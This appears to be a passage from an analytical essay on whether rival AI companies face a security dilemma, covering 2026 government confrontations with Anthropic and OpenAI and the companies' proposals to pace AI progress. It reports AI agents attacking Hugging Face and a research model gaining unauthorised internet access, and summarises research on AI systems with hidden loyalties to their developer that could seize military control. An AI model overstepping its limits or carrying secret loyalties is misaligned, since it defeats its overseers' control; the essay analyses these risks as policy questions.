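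The companies also share investors, suppliers and staff. Google owns part of Anthropic, most developers buy chips from Nvidia, and researchers move between laboratories so often that secrets are hard to keep. Shared interests can reassure people who have good reason to be nervous. Ethiopia once asked a neighbouring French territory to guarantee that it would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was the best possible guarantee, because the territory needed the revenue. Jervis gives this example but warns against relying too heavily on trade. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two countries went to war.

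Mutual dependence reassures rival companies only as long as they need each other. Superintelligence might let its owner design its own chips and do without most of its researchers, which would weaken these ties just when rivals most needed them. Shared investors are also less reassuring than they appear, because a fund that owns part of every company doesn't care which one wins, while the founders care very much. The movement of staff between companies is a better reason for calm. It spreads the leader's methods and shortens its lead before any company has a decisive advantage, which makes such an advantage less likely.

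The most damaging objection is that people survive losing a market. Companies fail all the time, and their employees find other jobs. Companies that fall behind also often recover, as Google did when it returned to the frontier after being slow to release a chatbot in 2022. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar point about countries, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. By Jervis's reasoning, parties that can survive a defeat should be relaxed about their rivals.

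AI companies have recovered from earlier defeats, which is a good reason for executives to be calmer than some of them are. But past recoveries cannot reassure those who think the next defeat will be different, because nobody has yet finished the race they fear losing. They would need to know that the loser would be all right even if they are correct. Jervis describes a 1970s plan to promise white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. Many were willing to stay as long as most others did, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when property would be nearly worthless. The promise would have made leaving easier, but it would probably have persuaded more of them to stay, because they would no longer have had a reason to hurry. Guaranteeing a place for AI companies that finish second could calm a race in the same way, provided that the guarantor was strong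 enough to make the winner honour the guarantee.

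## Whether governments keep AI companies from acting as sovereigns

AI companies are subject to governments that can tax them, regulate them, take them over and imprison their executives. Comparing them to rival states therefore seems wrong for two reasons. A company subject to a government cannot be sovereign, and a company that fears its rivals need not race them, because it can ask the government to restrain them. Three confrontations between the American government and AI companies in 2026 support the first claim much better than the second.

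### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sold Claude to the military under terms that forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The label required the military to remove Claude within 180 days and barred defence contractors from using it on government work.

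The Pentagon said it was afraid of what Anthropic could do. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company could alter a model's guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode and said it had no remote "kill switch". The Pentagon judged Anthropic as Britain had judged the German navy, by what it could do rather than what it said it wanted.

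The courts disagreed about whether that was enough. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law as unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, two to one, a parallel designation under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

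Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court's past reversals of rulings that favoured the executive suggest that it probably will, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

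The government could not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, and Anthropic could not get the government to buy Claude on its terms. The government still had far more power, since Hegseth could shut the company out with a letter, while Anthropic could only appeal to the government's own courts. But Anthropic survived the punishment and sold its shares to the public eight months later. The dispute also did not protect AI companies from one another. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI signed its own contract for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

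### A recall by export control

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners in cyber defence. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Amodei also reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

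On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic under export control law to block all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but was obeying it.

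The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. However, Anthropic had the most to gain from playing the problem down. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was.

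Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company was able to offer its models again. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In return, the company promised officials early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for their tests. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

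A company that had resisted requests complied with a legal order within hours, although it thought the order was mistaken and the product was reaching hundreds of millions of people. That is hard to reconcile with any claim that AI companies are already sovereign. But the government showed only that it could stop sales quickly, not that it could stop a company from pulling ahead, because the order was mainly about who could use the models. As Anthropic described it, American employees could presumably have kept using them for internal research, which compounds a company's lead.

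### Compliance without an order

OpenAI limited a model release at the government's request, without an order. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had done it because the government asked. RANE (2026) reported that the company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

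The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no basis in a statute. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a company that agrees to wait twelve days has little reason to. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the campaign group Protect Democracy went to court to obtain the framework, which was still secret in October.

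So the government could control when the leading companies released their products, even without a clear law behind it. But the companies may not be able to rely on the government for protection as a householder relies on the police, who enforce known rules against every burglar. AI companies face rules they may not be able to read, applied case by case by officials who have publicly attacked one of them. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family had invested. Strong authority used arbitrarily can therefore make a contest over power worse, because a company that takes this possibility seriously has a new reason to seek influence over the government and to fear a rival's influence.

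### Whether the state would still be stronger

Someone who believes in a decisive advantage can also reply that the government's strength in 2026 is irrelevant. Rivals fear what a company could do once it has superintelligence, when it might outgrow, capture or evade the state.

The contest model shows how much this matters. When winning is worth 100 and losing −100, two identical companies spend 50 each. Suppose they think there is a chance *q* that the government would undo the victory and leave both equally well off. The gap between winning and losing then shrinks from 200 to 200 × (1 − *q*), and since each company spends a quarter of the gap, each spends

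50 × (1 − *q*).

If the companies are 90% sure the government will be able to restrain the winner, each spends 5. If they give it a 20% chance, each spends 40. Even partial confidence in the government can therefore reduce spending on the race, but the companies must be confident in how strong the government will be when one of them wins. The events of 2026 are only indirect evidence of that future strength.

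#### Dependence on one supplier

A government that relies on a single company's AI cannot punish that company without hurting itself. Signs of this appeared in May, when the administration's lawyers defended its blacklisting of Anthropic in court while officials tried to work out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Keeping a copy of a model only partly solves this problem. The appeals court observed that the military could not use AI that stayed "trapped in amber", so it would always need new versions, and whoever trained them would shape how they behaved.

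Competition is the main obstacle to this route, because a government can switch to another company with models nearly as good, as the Pentagon did. It can also insist on buying from several suppliers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Buying elsewhere would help much less if one company were far ahead.

#### Political influence

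A company could instead persuade or pay the people who make the rules. The AI industry already spends heavily on politics. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

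AI companies' political efforts partly cancel each other out, and their money has not protected them from the government. Politicians also need votes from a public that is increasingly hostile to AI. A company with a decisive economic advantage could outspend every opponent at once, and its AI might be far better than any lobbyist at finding arguments, allies and embarrassing secrets. But it would also be the country's most conspicuous target, and in a democracy a very rich company can unite everyone else against it.

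#### Secret capabilities

Officials can't stop a project they don't know about. Under the voluntary framework, companies offer their models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, so a company that kept its best model for its own research might have nothing to submit. Segal warns that a sudden advance inside a laboratory could surprise governments.

Large AI projects are hard to hide completely because they use enormous amounts of electricity, buy chips from a few suppliers, and employ people who talk to friends at other companies. An outsider could learn from this that a large project was under way, but not how well it worked. Employees are the most likely source of that information, and a company whose AI did most of the research could tell fewer of them.

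#### Seizing power with AI's help

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the most extreme route, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup could fail because enough of them refused. AI that could do their jobs would remove that safeguard. The report's three main concerns are AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties hidden by their developer, and a small group having exclusive access to abilities such as planning, hacking and weapons design. It considers heads of state, generals and the leaders of AI companies as possible plotters.

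Secret loyalties in AI systems matter most for a company, because it has no army. It could sell the armed forces systems that were secretly loyal to it and wait. Once those systems ran the drones, communications and planning, the company would secretly control weapons it would otherwise have to defeat.

For this plan to work, the armed forces would have to give AI systems much more control than they have so far. The hidden loyalty would have to survive testing by the buyer and retraining for military use, and the people who planted it would have to keep quiet for years. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for hidden loyalties, models that refuse to help with coups, and wider sharing of powerful capabilities so that no small group has them alone. An army that used several developers' systems to check one another would be harder to take over this way. Nuclear-armed states abroad might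 also refuse to accept the result.

Michael's memorandum about Claude expressed a mild form of this worry, that a supplier might keep control of a system after the military had come to depend on it. There is no good evidence that Anthropic planned to do this, but a government should consider the possibility with every supplier. Excluding one company for stating its terms openly does not help the government find a company that hides them.

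### When the state takes over

The government might also end the race between companies by taking control of the winner. In 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI might eventually become a government project.

The US government has taken over private companies before. In December 1917, President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways for the war effort under a power Congress had given him. Congress then guaranteed the owners an income based on their earlier earnings, so in effect they kept their profits but had no control until they got the railways back in 1920. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A takeover of a leading AI company would therefore be easiest to defend if Congress had voted for it, but Congress might take longer to act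 than the company's advantage lasted.

Working through a company is quicker than buying it. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that decides when a company can start earning money from a model can ask for a lot in return. Safety tests may be a reasonable request, but the government could use the same leverage to make demands about what a model says or who gets it first. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access before an election while refusing the Democrats. The company would keep its name, owners and customers, but politicians would be using its lead to stay in office.

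Government control would reassure AI companies only if it covered all of them. If the state took over only the leading company, the others would face a rival backed by the army and the tax system, and might reasonably be more frightened than before.

Foreign governments would have no such reassurance, whatever happened to the American companies. The order of 12 June cut off allies as well as enemies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch" and wanted AI that Europe controlled. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If governments come to own or direct the leading developers, the contest over power will be between states, which, unlike companies, have no authority above them. The security dilemma would then apply in its original form, with the added danger that a state that expected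 to lose could attack.

### Checks on companies and on the state

The opposite worry is that companies already decide too much. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) was published on 1 March 2026, three days after Anthropic's refusal. It argues that companies should be free to innovate but should not have "private sovereignty" over national security, because a company with strategic AI could shape a country's defence without answering to voters. It calls for elected governments to make those decisions, with contracts that provide for audits, incident reports and limits on scope.

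The criticism poorly describes what Anthropic did, although nobody elected Amodei and the principle is sound. A supplier that declines to sell for two purposes leaves the government free to find another supplier, as the Pentagon did. Limits on scope were also what Anthropic had asked for. The criticism would be much stronger against a company whose AI the government could not replace, because that company's terms of sale would become national policy.

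In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that AI could not "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". To restrain the state, he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and making the use of such weapons abroad accountable to courts and legislatures, perhaps through a legal panel with an off switch. He argued that soldiers are more likely than drones to object to an illegal order. He also wanted to stop the government from buying personal data for mass analysis, and to give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as good as the AI used against them.

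He proposed restraining companies with rules like those for aircraft. Independent experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He thought stricter measures might become necessary later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. They may be right, since rich companies can more easily afford testing. But he was also asking for a power that officials could use against Anthropic, and the company repeated the request in its statement of 12 June, just after the government had withdrawn Anthropic's best product.

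The proposals do less to address the danger that most concerns a rival, which is that a competitor will gain a permanent lead. Amodei compared modern AI companies to the East India Company and said they needed more internal separation of powers than most businesses have. His example was Anthropic's trust, which the company set up voluntarily, and he did not propose requiring other companies to have one. Tests for automated research would at least warn officials that a lead might soon compound. But concentration of power is not among the four dangers, so a regulator would have no clear reason to block a well-behaved model that was about to put its owner permanently ahead.

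## What the 2026 proposals to slow down reveal

Starting in June 2026, people at the leading American AI companies asked for AI to advance more slowly. This counts against the argument that their employers are competing for a decisive advantage, because a company that expects the winner to take control, and wants to be the winner, has little reason to ask for a slower race. It might do so if it thought it could not win, since a slower race would at least delay someone else's victory. It might also fear a disaster more than defeat, or expect to be able to check that its rivals were slowing down too. But a company gives up little by asking, so what it did alone is better evidence of its aims than what it offered to do if everyone joined in.

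### What they asked everyone to do

On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, which Axios says no frontier developer had explicitly done before. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the requirements for a pause. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. These requirements were still unmet five days later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

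By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories urged the US government to support an international framework for pacing AI, which means limiting how fast its capabilities advance without stopping development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

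On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). According to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself when necessary, but that this won't be enough without international coordination to enforce safety standards.

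OpenAI was speeding up at the same time. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, the company published figures on how much research its AI agents were doing, as Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Two days later, it disclosed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), in January he had thought it impossible to slow down because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both reasons concern the danger of AI rather than the trustworthiness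 of rivals, so he had apparently become more afraid of a disaster without becoming much more confident that others would stop.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

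Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that the limits on speed required coordination across the industry, and that some forms of coordination would need government support because they were "legally challenging".

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026). In an interview that weekend, Altman suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action, Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*.

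On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the government's response, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

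### What they did alone

OpenAI paused some of its work unilaterally. Altman said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

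These pauses slowed OpenAI down, but they are weak evidence that it would give up a chance to win. They came after OpenAI failed to contain its own models, a problem that a company interested only in profit would also want to fix before its agents attacked someone else. OpenAI also lost little ground in the race. It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the August pause and had tied for first place within a week.

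Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators in October, when it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November.

Amodei announced Anthropic's largest steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could lengthen. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). According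 to Parekh, Anthropic moved staff from capability research to safety and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay in pretraining as "very substantial". The delay is at least six weeks, which is a long time in this race because no company has led by much more than three months since GPT-4. But the effect on capability is modest. If two companies start level, capability doubles every four months, and one company makes no progress for six weeks, its rival will end up about 1.3 times as capable. Anthropic should lose less than this because it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

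The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the November essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the most dangerous kind. Six waits would then add at most 84 days.

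The same wait would set a company back further if progress sped up. If capability doubled every four months, a company that stood still for 14 days would fall about 8% behind a rival that had been level with it. If capability doubled every month, the rival would be nearly 1.4 times as capable. Anthropic has therefore made its promise at a time when keeping it would set the company back only slightly. Keeping it once AI does most of the research would be much stronger evidence that its leaders fear a disaster more than defeat.

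Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That is roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic has accepted on its own, and the difference roughly measures how much of its restraint depends on its rivals.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. That description also fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow down as long as the others do. Katzke and Futerman see this kind of "trust dilemma" between states. The table shows how much one company values each outcome in the two games.

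| | Both slow down | It races, rival slows down | Both race | It slows down, rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The games differ only in whether a company would rather join a rival that has slowed down or overtake it. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so proof that the rival has slowed down doesn't change the company's best choice. In the assurance game, let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the company should slow down if *p* is more than 50%.

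A belief in decisive advantage makes the assurance game harder even for a company that doesn't want to win. Suppose that slowing down alone would mean permanent defeat, worth −3 to the company instead of 0. It should then slow down only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If its leaders also want control for themselves, they may assign a value above 4 to overtaking a rival that has stopped, which would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

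Support for a binding limit fits both games, because in both a company does better if everyone slows down than if everyone races. The games differ in what a company would do once it knew the others had stopped. Pachocki finds it absurd to race at all costs, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Both men seem to prefer a general slowdown to winning. Anthropic's June report sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. It called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". But Anthropic was warning about what another developer might do, not stating its own preference.

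On balance, the statements fit an assurance game better. Most of them ask for assurance that others will slow down, and none suggests that the speaker would refuse to slow down after getting it. This is only weak evidence about the companies' real preferences, because a company that planned to cheat would not announce it.

The incentives look different when China is included. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. He is asking American companies to slow down together while China stays behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Taken literally, that objection would disappear if China could prove it would pause. But he added that if China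 pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", and someone who believes that will demand a great deal of proof.

### Fear, or a way out of competition

Some people at these companies fear losing control of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with much of this and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His statement came about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing. However, neither man decides how fast Anthropic develops AI.

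The writer Cory Doctorow thinks the companies' leaders fear competition rather than their products. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he points out that customers can switch chatbots very easily. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change suppliers with a click. Each company must keep paying for a better model just to keep its customers. The companies could escape this by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids it and cheap Chinese models would take their customers. Doctorow suspects that frightening talk of superintelligence is a way to get the government to solve both problems. If he is right, the companies are behaving like a cartel, and profit alone can explain their leaders' conduct.

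Doctorow doubts that these companies can make money on each customer, but this part of his case is weak because Anthropic's revenue was by then well above what it spent on computing. His main point does not depend on this, since a profitable company would also save money if it could build its next model later. Amodei's wish for tighter controls on exports to China also fits Doctorow's account. The account fits less well with the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted some delay alone, because a cartel protects its members only if they slow down together.

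Some critics also suspect that the leader wants a slowdown to keep the current ranking in place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning when he called for a slowdown. The Chinese article *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Scared by Silicon Valley's 'AI Brakes' Talk", Huxiu, 2026) argues that a follower that slows down will never catch up. It adds that outside audits and compulsory standards would write the current ranking into law.

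If that were the whole explanation, companies further behind should have objected. But Musk, whose company xAI trailed Anthropic on independent tests, backed the plan at once. The suspicion is more convincing for China, whose developers would gain little from a plan meant to preserve the American lead.

The *Huxiu* article also finds a contradiction in Pachocki's essay. His strongest reason to keep training better models quickly is to build defences against other dangerous AI. Every company could use that reason to justify going fastest, and the article concludes that only the half of his advice that favours training quickly will have any effect.

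Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the White House accord as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If they are, why do they need anyone's help to slow down? No law obliges a company to train its next model as soon as it can. The pauses of 2026 show that companies can slow down for a few weeks without disaster, so the petition's claim that no company can do so alone is too strong. But in an assurance game, a company that is free to slow down may still not know whether its rivals will, and that uncertainty matters much more for a delay of six months than for one of six weeks.

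Amodei's partial answer is what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. Competition for staff may well spread practices that take little effort, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

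The companies' growing investment in computing is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. Altman put off OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering. More computing power does not rule out a slowdown, since the chips could serve customers or safety research. But it does leave a company ready to speed up again, which would be sensible whether the company sincerely wanted to slow down but doubted its rivals or never meant to slow down at all.

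### What would make restraint safe

Each company would have to find out quickly if a rival broke an agreement. Suppose an agreement lasts a year and a company that keeps it gets 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. A company that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and starts racing again, and 1 a year after that. Cheating is the better choice only if it stays hidden for more than eight months, so moderately good inspection could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But this assumes that the rival can catch up. If three months of secret progress gave the cheater a lead that nobody could close, inspectors would have to discover the cheating before then.

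Embedded evaluators are the most promising means of inspection so far, because they can see how a company uses its models internally. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it was observing its 14-day wait. Even they might find it difficult, since the rule allows a new model to work on safety and security during the wait. Research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful, so the evaluators would have to judge what a project was for. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help it apply the same standard to both.

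Evaluators would also need to be able to warn others in time. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication. Such terms are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but a long delay would defeat the purpose if a secret lead could compound. Someone must then be able to punish a company that cheats. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A morally binding accord provides no such penalties, whereas Amodei's proposed law would go much further by letting the government or licensed testers block a company's releases and internal training.

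None of this would reveal a project at a company that refused to admit evaluators, or one in another country. Goldstein thinks enforcing a pause would require monitoring the supply of AI chips. Anthropic points out that earlier arms control agreements took decades to build, which is longer than AI developers have.

Until China can be included, American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Two 90-day legal waits would use up about six months of it if each delayed the next model by its full length. The real delay would probably be shorter, since research could continue with older models. Amodei also hopes that export controls will lengthen the lead.

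American antitrust law is an obstacle because it punishes agreements between competitors far more readily than decisions that each makes alone. Anthropic can delay its own model, but it could face legal trouble if it agreed with OpenAI that both would delay. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. That case is a good reason to be wary of letting companies agree among themselves to develop a technology more slowly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

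A narrow exemption could let companies agree on safety tests and waiting periods while still forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or wages. Evaluators could report to a government agency, so rivals could learn whether a company was keeping to the limit without seeing its plans. If a law imposed the same limit on every frontier developer, the companies would need even less of an exemption, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.
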